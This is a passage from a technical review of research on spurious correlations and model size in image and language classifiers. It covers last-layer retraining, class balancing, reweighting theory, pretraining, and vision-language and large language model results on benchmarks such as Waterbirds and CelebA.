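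One objection is that most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet. If a network can tell bird species apart before it sees Waterbirds, it is a poor test of whether training on Waterbirds teaches it about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this objection with a ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy after a refit on held-out data.

| How the network got its features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
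|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

For Waterbirds the objection is largely right. A network never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%, while one trained only on Waterbirds barely beat chance. Izmailov and colleagues got similar results and advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. Their ConvNext Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

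However, the 53.9% doesn't show that the background kept the network from learning the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the small training set, and another of their results supports this explanation. They trained a whole network from random weights on an even smaller set of roughly 500 held-out images, balanced across groups so that the background didn't help, and worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. A fairer control would be a network trained from random weights on a balanced set as large as the original.

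CelebA is much better evidence, because its training set is over 30 times as large. For the network that started from random weights, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. That network must have learned a usable feature for hair colour from CelebA itself, despite the correlation with gender.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared dozens of architectures and pretraining methods, using 78 trained models each for Waterbirds and CelebA. On both datasets, worst-group accuracy after a refit rose almost linearly with average accuracy. The relationship was looser before the refit, and on Waterbirds many models with quite different average accuracies had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%. Networks with higher average accuracy therefore tended to have better core features but did not necessarily use them. The pattern was weak on a chest X-ray dataset, where the refit also rarely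 helped.

### When the core feature really is missing

Small artificial datasets let researchers train from random weights and control the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits into five classes, each associated with a colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| Colour matches the class in | ERM | After a refit |
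|---|---|---|
| 80% of training images | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 95%, ERM loses about 54 points and the refit recovers 51, so nearly all of the failure is in the last layer. At 99.5%, the refit still leaves a gap of 14 points. The network represents the shapes of the digits, but less well than it would have without the colours.

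A harder task used Dominoes images, in which the photograph of a car or truck was the core feature and the digit was the spurious one. A refit did almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but much worse when it always matched.

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone and refitted its last layer to classify the cars and trucks, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%. Features learned for one task can thus be somewhat useful for another, so decoding a feature from a network doesn't prove that the network learned it during training. The network trained on digits that always matched did about as well as this control, so it had apparently learned almost nothing specific to cars and trucks.

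Here the model lacks the core feature, but the 2020 argument doesn't apply, because there are no minority examples to memorize if the spurious feature is always right.

Retraining the last layer can also do little to change which feature a model relies on, even when the training data include examples that break the correlation. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, and a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of images where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

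### Memorized images make poor refit data

Refitting the last layer on training images works less well than refitting it on held-out images, and the 2020 argument may explain why. If the earlier layers have memorized a photograph of a blond man, their features already indicate the right label through details specific to that photograph. A new last layer can then fit the photograph without relying more on hair color.

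Kirichenko and colleagues compared three kinds of refit, all with balanced groups. In the last column, the minority images came from the training set, but the network had been trained without them.

| Worst-group accuracy | Training images | Held-out images | Training images, minority unseen by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 80.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
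| MultiNLI | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.5% |

The first and last columns draw on the same pool of images for the refit. On CelebA, keeping the minority images away from the network until the refit raised worst-group accuracy by more than 8 points. It had the same effect on CivilComments, a small one on MultiNLI and none on Waterbirds. (The paper says that it helped on every dataset, but its Waterbirds figure is slightly lower.)

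This is fairly direct evidence that a network treats the minority examples it trained on differently from new ones, and that the difference lies in the layers before the last. It agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that most memorization on CIFAR-100 happens in those layers. So the memorization may be in the features even when the last layer causes the network not to use the core feature. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) builds its method around the same precaution, retraining the classifier on data kept separate from the rest of training.

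The refit also needs group labels, or at least data in which the correlation is absent. This requirement hardly matters for diagnosis, where the labels serve only to show what the frozen features contain. It matters more if the refit is meant to repair the model, although a small labelled set is enough. *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out that a refit doesn't require collecting more minority data. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a later method by Qiu and others that needs no balanced set. Instead, it withholds random training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

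### How much weight a small refit needs

A last-layer refit often has a few hundred features and a few hundred examples, which puts it between the small models where reweighting works and the large ones where it fails. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar worked out what the weights should be in this range in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025). Their theory covers a rare and a common label with no spurious feature, though they say it extends to groups.

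They assume normally distributed features and a squared loss, and let the number of features d and the number of refit examples n grow in a fixed ratio δ = d/n, which is below 1. If a share π₊ of the examples has the rare label and π₋ the common one, the two labels have equal error when each rare example gets a weight of

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

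The first term is the usual weight. The second corrects for the size of the model and vanishes as the amount of data grows without limit. With 100 features and 500 examples, 100 of them rare, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7.

The formula applies only if δ is below 2π₊, so the number of rare examples must exceed half the number of features. With fewer rare examples, no weight can equalize the errors. Reweighting therefore starts to weaken before the model is large enough to fit all the training data.

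Stromberg and colleagues also argue that this weight minimizes the higher of the two errors, provided that raising the weight always lowers the error on the rare label. Under their equations, that condition can fail. With 175 features instead of 100, and an average signal of length 2, the formula gives a weight of 25 and an error of 10.3% on both labels, while the usual weight of 4 gives at most 9.1% on either label. A very large weight makes the fit depend on a few rare examples, including their noise.

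In theory, weighting works better than subsampling here, which is not the case for models that fit every example. With 100 features, a weight of 7 gives an error of 5.5%, while subsampling gives 9.1%. Discarding data hurts more when the model can't fit every example.

The choice of d is less clear in real networks. Stromberg and colleagues refitted a ResNet34 and found that three combinations of its features accounted for 99% of the features' variance on CelebA, and two did on a CIFAR10 task. With these values of d, the formula correctly predicted that smaller refit sets need larger weights. On CelebA, the formula's weight did much better than the usual weight with 20 examples, but neither weight was the best with 1,000. The CIFAR10 results with 20 examples are noisy because a set that small has only one or two rare images.

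### What the refits change in the 2020 argument

The 2020 Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on frozen features, and the success of the small ones showed that those features contained enough information about birds. The large models did worse because of how they weighted their features, so these experiments could only show a failure to use the core feature. The same is true of the theorem's linear model.

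The 2020 runs on subsampled Waterbirds were in effect last-layer refits on balanced data, before that method had a name. Larger models did better in those runs, which agrees with Menon and colleagues' claim that size can help after correction.

The success of refitting the last layer is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' result, but it rules out the stronger reading that large models memorize minority examples and therefore never learn what a bird looks like. The harm they found on Waterbirds comes from the last layer as trained, and refitting that layer on a few hundred balanced images could probably undo most of it.

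The CelebA result is less settled, because that experiment trained the whole network from random weights, so a wider network could have learned different features. The closest evidence is Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50, which also started from random weights and learned a good feature for hair colour. But they trained it with ERM on randomly altered images, and they don't report whether it fitted every training example. Refitting the last layers of the 2020 networks at each width would show whether the wide ones had learned hair colour as well as the narrow ones.

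## Model size under ordinary training and with pretraining

In the 2020 experiments, increasing model size did harm only with reweighting, and none of the networks was pretrained and then fine-tuned in full. In practice, people without group labels use ERM, and they usually fine-tune a network pretrained on a large general dataset. The evidence is more favorable to large models in that setting.

### Deeper and wider networks under ERM

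Pham and colleagues trained several families of networks with ERM, varying their depth or width. The image networks were ResNets of 18 to 152 layers, VGG networks, and narrowed versions of ResNet-18 and of MobileNet. They used BERT for MultiNLI. Besides the three familiar tasks, they had networks detect lipstick in CelebA photographs, with earrings as the spurious attribute. They trained each network until its accuracy on the training set was at or near 100%.

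| Worst-group error as size grows | Pretrained | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Falls | Flat |
| MultiNLI | Falls | Flat |
| CelebA, hair colour | Flat | Flat |
| CelebA, lipstick | Flat | Flat |

The largest gain they quote is on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. They don't say whether this is a difference in percentage points or a fraction of the ResNet-18's error. If the ResNet-18's error was around 60%, a relative reduction of 18.39% would be about 11 percentage points.

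The flat results for networks trained from random weights agree with the 2020 paper, whose ERM models did badly at every size. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because a network trained only on those 4,795 photographs learns little about birds. CelebA is large enough for a network to learn hair colour from scratch, so the flat trend there is more informative.

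The choice of training settings limits the conclusions. Every network in a series used the same settings, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The settings also differed between the two columns of the table. For ResNets of varying depth, the learning rate was 20 times as high when training from random weights as with pretraining. Pham and colleagues reshuffled the training, validation and test sets to check that the trends were stable, but this would not reveal a poor choice of settings.

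Worst-group error was also high throughout. In Pham and colleagues' comparison with published group DRO results, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA hair colour and 67.5% on MultiNLI, against 84.6%, 88.3% and 77.7% for group DRO. The ERM figure for Waterbirds is about 20 points below the one in the 2019 experiments. The finding that larger models do no harm therefore often means only that poor worst-group accuracy did not get worse. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO to anyone who has group labels.

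### Balancing the labels before increasing the size

LaBonte and colleagues argue that these trends are too pessimistic because one label had more examples than the other. CelebA has 5.7 times as many photographs of non-blond people as of blond people. Balancing the labels doesn't require knowing the groups, and it uses the same methods as balancing groups: discarding examples of the common label (subsetting), drawing the rare label more often (upsampling) or multiplying its loss (upweighting).

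The pretrained networks were fine-tuned without early stopping. The main networks reached a training loss of about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on CelebA and CivilComments. On CelebA, they were trained for about three times the usual number of steps.

Under upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the minority group within the rare label, such as blond men, whose photographs they saw repeatedly. The theory of loss weights is another reason to expect this result, since a fixed weight does not change the classifier that a linear model eventually approaches. Early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse if the researchers chose the stopping point well.

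Subsetting did not collapse in this way, but whether it helped depended on where the small groups were. The group counts show why:

| | Before subsetting | After subsetting |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| CelebA: share of men who are blond | 2% | 11% |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 | About 56 |
| Waterbirds: majority fraction | 95% | 95% |

On CelebA, subsetting keeps every blond man and makes gender less predictive of hair colour. On Waterbirds, it discards more than two-thirds of the landbirds on water but leaves the correlation between bird type and background as strong as before. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell.

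LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a mixture, which discards some examples with the more common label and then upsamples the rarer label until the two are balanced. Of the four methods, the mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). Subsetting remained the best on CelebA (74.1%).

When the labels were suitably balanced, larger models generally did better. LaBonte and colleagues tested six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent family of image networks, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. Worst-group accuracy rose with size by up to 12 points among models that fitted the whole training set and by up to 40 points among models that did not. The 40-point gain has little bearing on the 2020 argument, because no size of BERT fitted all of MultiNLI, and a very small BERT may just be poor at the task.

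The 12 points matter more because they come from models in the size range where Sagawa and colleagues found harm. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving as models grew well beyond the size at which they first fitted every training image. On CivilComments, it declined slightly past that point. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the two image datasets may have a harmless spurious-core information ratio, but they don't explain why the results differ. Their suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which increasing model size was harmful on both image datasets.

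Without balancing, or with the wrong kind of balancing, the trend with model size was flat or downward, and it was worst on CivilComments. The trend also depended on architecture. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet series with their own settings, balancing the labels made the trend on Waterbirds much more favourable, both for whole networks and for the last layer alone. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend, even though larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks had improved on that dataset.

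### How widely each group's features spread

Unequal accuracy remained after the labels were equal in number, and LaBonte and colleagues looked for a cause in the features that reach the last layer. For each group, they computed the covariance matrix of those features and its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, which is the variance along the direction in which the group spreads most. They then compared the two groups that share a label y:

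$$\rho^{(y)}=\frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group with label }y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group with label }y)}$$

This ratio was at least 1 for every label in every run, except one label in one CelebA run. Minority examples therefore spread more widely than majority examples with the same label. A wider spread could put more of them on the wrong side of the boundary, even if the boundary were equally far from both groups' centres.

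The label with the highest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups in 9 of 12 runs, compared with the five or six expected by chance. But the group with the largest eigenvalue did not always have the lowest accuracy. Small samples can also inflate the largest eigenvalue, because with 56 images some direction will show a large spread by chance. The analysis used only one network size per dataset, so it doesn't show whether larger networks narrow the spread.

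### How pretraining could make the core feature cheaper

Pham and colleagues found that size helped only pretrained networks, and left the reason to future work. One possible reason, based on the 2020 argument, is that a pretrained network already has features for recognizing birds, and a larger one usually has better features, so relying on the bird should require less memorization.

In the standard setting of the 2020 simulations, relying on the core feature leaves about 476 points to memorize, and relying on the spurious feature leaves 300. If pretraining halved the standard deviation of the core noise, relying on the core feature would leave only about 68. The mixture of the two features that leaves the fewest points to memorize would then misclassify about 7% of new minority points, down from 54%.

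This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies measured core noise with and without pretraining or counted memorized examples at each size. Pretraining could also make backgrounds easier to recognize, which would have the opposite effect.

Some earlier results fit this explanation. In the last-layer refits, features from ImageNet alone worked much better on Waterbirds than on CelebA, and size likewise helped Pham and colleagues' pretrained networks on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Size still hurt the 2020 Waterbirds models, which also used pretrained features. Those features were frozen, so a larger model did not make the bird easier to recognize.

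The closest test is *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), which examines another spurious feature in MultiNLI. In that dataset, the second sentence usually follows from the first if the two share most of their words. The HANS test set includes pairs that break this rule. For example, "The doctor who called the judge left" does not imply "The judge left". A second test set, PAWS, includes pairs of questions that contain the same words but mean different things. RoBERTa, in the table, has the same design as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text.

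| Accuracy | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, from random weights | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base, pretrained | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large, pretrained | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base, pretrained | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large, pretrained | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining and larger size both improved accuracy on HANS. Tu and colleagues traced the gain to a small number of counterexamples in the training data. MultiNLI has 393,000 training pairs, including 727 in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. Removing training pairs of this kind, starting with those that overlapped most, reduced most pretrained networks to chance accuracy once 6.4% were gone. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference.

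The networks had therefore learned something from the rare examples that helped them classify new ones. Longer training strengthened this effect. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, while the network was still fitting the counterexamples. In the 2020 argument, by contrast, fitting the last few minority examples does not improve accuracy on new ones.

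On PAWS, by contrast, neither pretraining nor model size helped much. When Tu and colleagues trained networks directly on examples of each kind, the networks quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. Telling apart two questions with the same words is hard even for a pretrained network. The hypothesis predicts little benefit in such a case, but so does the simpler explanation that pretrained networks need fewer examples to learn most things. Measuring memorization might have helped distinguish between the two explanations, but Tu and colleagues did not do so.

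### Evidence that pretraining does not remove bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, reach a less hopeful conclusion. They argue that pretraining helps a model handle inputs unlike anything in its training set, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones, but does not correct a biased training set. Their theorem concerns logistic regression on a fixed set of features, with training inputs that lie in a subspace W of all possible inputs. Gradient descent from starting weights w_init then ends at

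$$\hat w = w^*_{\mathrm{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to every training input, and training does not change it. Waterbirds contains all four combinations of bird and background, so in a model of this kind better starting weights would not change the final weight on the background.

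The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, so it does not apply to models that can fit every training example. Soudry and colleagues' max-margin result applies to those models, and there too the limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights. In a linear model, pretraining can therefore reduce reliance on the background only by supplying better features, and the theorem assumes that the features are fixed.

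The experiments are a more serious challenge, because fine-tuning could change the features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint's colour correlated with the label, then fine-tuned pretrained networks on them. When the correlation was absent at test time, the networks had almost no effective robustness, meaning they were hardly more accurate than one would predict for networks trained from scratch with the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

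That definition removes most of the apparent conflict with Pham and colleagues, who report plain worst-group error. A large pretrained network could make far fewer errors on the worst group than a small one and still have zero effective robustness, if the improvement was in line with its higher overall accuracy. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) also does not adjust for overall accuracy. It tests whether ImageNet classifiers rank photographs that contain only a class's spurious feature below real examples of the class, and finds that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet helped when the architecture stayed the same.

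Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 64 balanced photographs gave a more robust hair-colour classifier than fine-tuning on all of CelebA. With a good pretrained network, removing the correlation from the data can evidently matter more than having a lot of data.

### Vision-language models without fine-tuning

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to match images with text. They can classify a photograph without training on the task by choosing the description that matches it best, which is called zero-shot classification. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can conflict with the type of car.

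They also picked out 11 sets of models that differed only in the size of the image network. Within each set, the model family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares the network cuts an image into) stayed the same.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with parameters, all models | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
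| Rank correlation with training data size, all models | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with size, matched models | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Matched comparisons up / down | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

The results behind the average fall of 4.2 points differ between model families. The 26 comparisons cover every pair of sizes within the 11 sets, so many of them share a model. Between the smallest and largest model in each set, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell in all five sets from the SigLIP family, by 5 to 32 points. In the six CLIP and CLIPA sets, it rose by 6 to 8 points in four, stayed level in one and fell by 46 points in the last. Accuracy often changed erratically between the smallest and largest sizes. In one CLIP set, for example, it went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and then 78.4% as size grew. These figures do not support a general rule that larger models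 do better or worse.

Training data looks like a better predictor than model size. Models trained on a curated dataset of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the two averages cover different sets of models.

In *From What to How* (2025), by contrast, larger CLIP models were consistently better at ranking real images of a class above spurious ones. The two results may be compatible, because worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold between two labels and a ranking score does not. In zero-shot classification, the wording of the descriptions sets that threshold. A model biased towards "urban" for every car would have low worst-group accuracy even if the background had no effect on its predictions. When Sarridis and colleagues tried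 other descriptions, the correlation between parameters and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

Tests of models that also generate text have done little to clarify whether size matters. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on questions with misleading visual cues. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tied for the highest score, 37.9%, which was below chance. The two models come from different families, so the tie doesn't isolate the effect of size.

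### Large language models

Fine-tuning studies of large language models are closer to the 2020 set-up, but few vary size carefully. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, document questions and instruction following. They planted patterns, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer, in 10% or 90% of the training data. They write that larger models "may be more robust overall" but call the evidence inconclusive. Their 162 trained models correspond to one run for each combination of size, method, dataset and share of data with the pattern, so chance differences could easily hide a modest effect.

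*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports a clearer exception, in which the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one after fine-tuning on Yelp reviews where writing style was a misleading cue. The paper suggests that better models may be better at detecting subtle cues. This is consistent with the 2020 argument, since a large model that detects the spurious feature more clearly has a higher information ratio.

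Other studies put the misleading pattern in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that larger Llama 2 chat models relied more on spurious cues when judging whether one sentence follows from another, with and without worked examples in the prompt. A survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), finds the same tendency across several studies. The survey suggests that larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples, including misleading ones.

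The effect of model size also depends on the kind of context. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much a distracting word in the prompt raised the model's score for that word. In the Pythia family, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this increase fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when the context stated something false about the question, but rose from 1.68 to 2.78 when the context was random. A second family showed the same two trends. Reliance on misleading cues is therefore probably not a single quantity that changes in one direction with model size.

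### Which results conflict

The table leaves out zero-shot and prompting studies because their models never trained on the groups in question and so had no minority examples to memorize. "Fits all" means zero or nearly zero training error, at least in the larger models.

| Study | Objective | What grows | Starting weights | Stopping point | Worst group as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Group-reweighted | Width | Random | Fits all | Worse |
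| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Group-reweighted | Random features | Frozen pretrained network | Fits all | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both | ERM | As above | As above | Fits all | Bad at every size |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both | Group-subsampled | As above | As above | Fits all | Better |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Depth or width | Random | Fits all | Flat |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Depth or width | Pretrained | Fits all | Better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
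| Tu and colleagues | ERM | Depth and width | Pretrained | Best of 20 epochs on ordinary data | Better on HANS, mixed on PAWS |
| LaBonte and colleagues | No class balancing, or the wrong kind | Depth and width | Pretrained | Fits all, except MultiNLI | Flat or worse |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable class balancing | Depth and width | Pretrained | Fits all, except MultiNLI | Mostly better |

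Most of these results concern different questions, because the later studies did not use group reweighting. Class weights lose their effect late in training, which supports the 2020 account because it is another example of loss weights becoming ineffective in a network that fits all its training data.

For pretrained networks trained without class balancing, Pham and colleagues found that increasing model size never hurt, while LaBonte and colleagues found that it sometimes did. This is the closest the studies come to a direct conflict. However, LaBonte and colleagues saw the worst declines on CivilComments, which Pham and colleagues did not test, and the two groups used different optimizers and learning rates. On Waterbirds, their results differ mainly in how much size helps.

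None of these studies fine-tuned pretrained networks of several sizes with group reweighting until the networks fitted every example. That experiment would test the two sides of the argument against each other. The theory of loss weights implies that reweighting would lose its effect in the larger networks, but those networks might still do well on the minority if pretraining makes the core feature clean enough.
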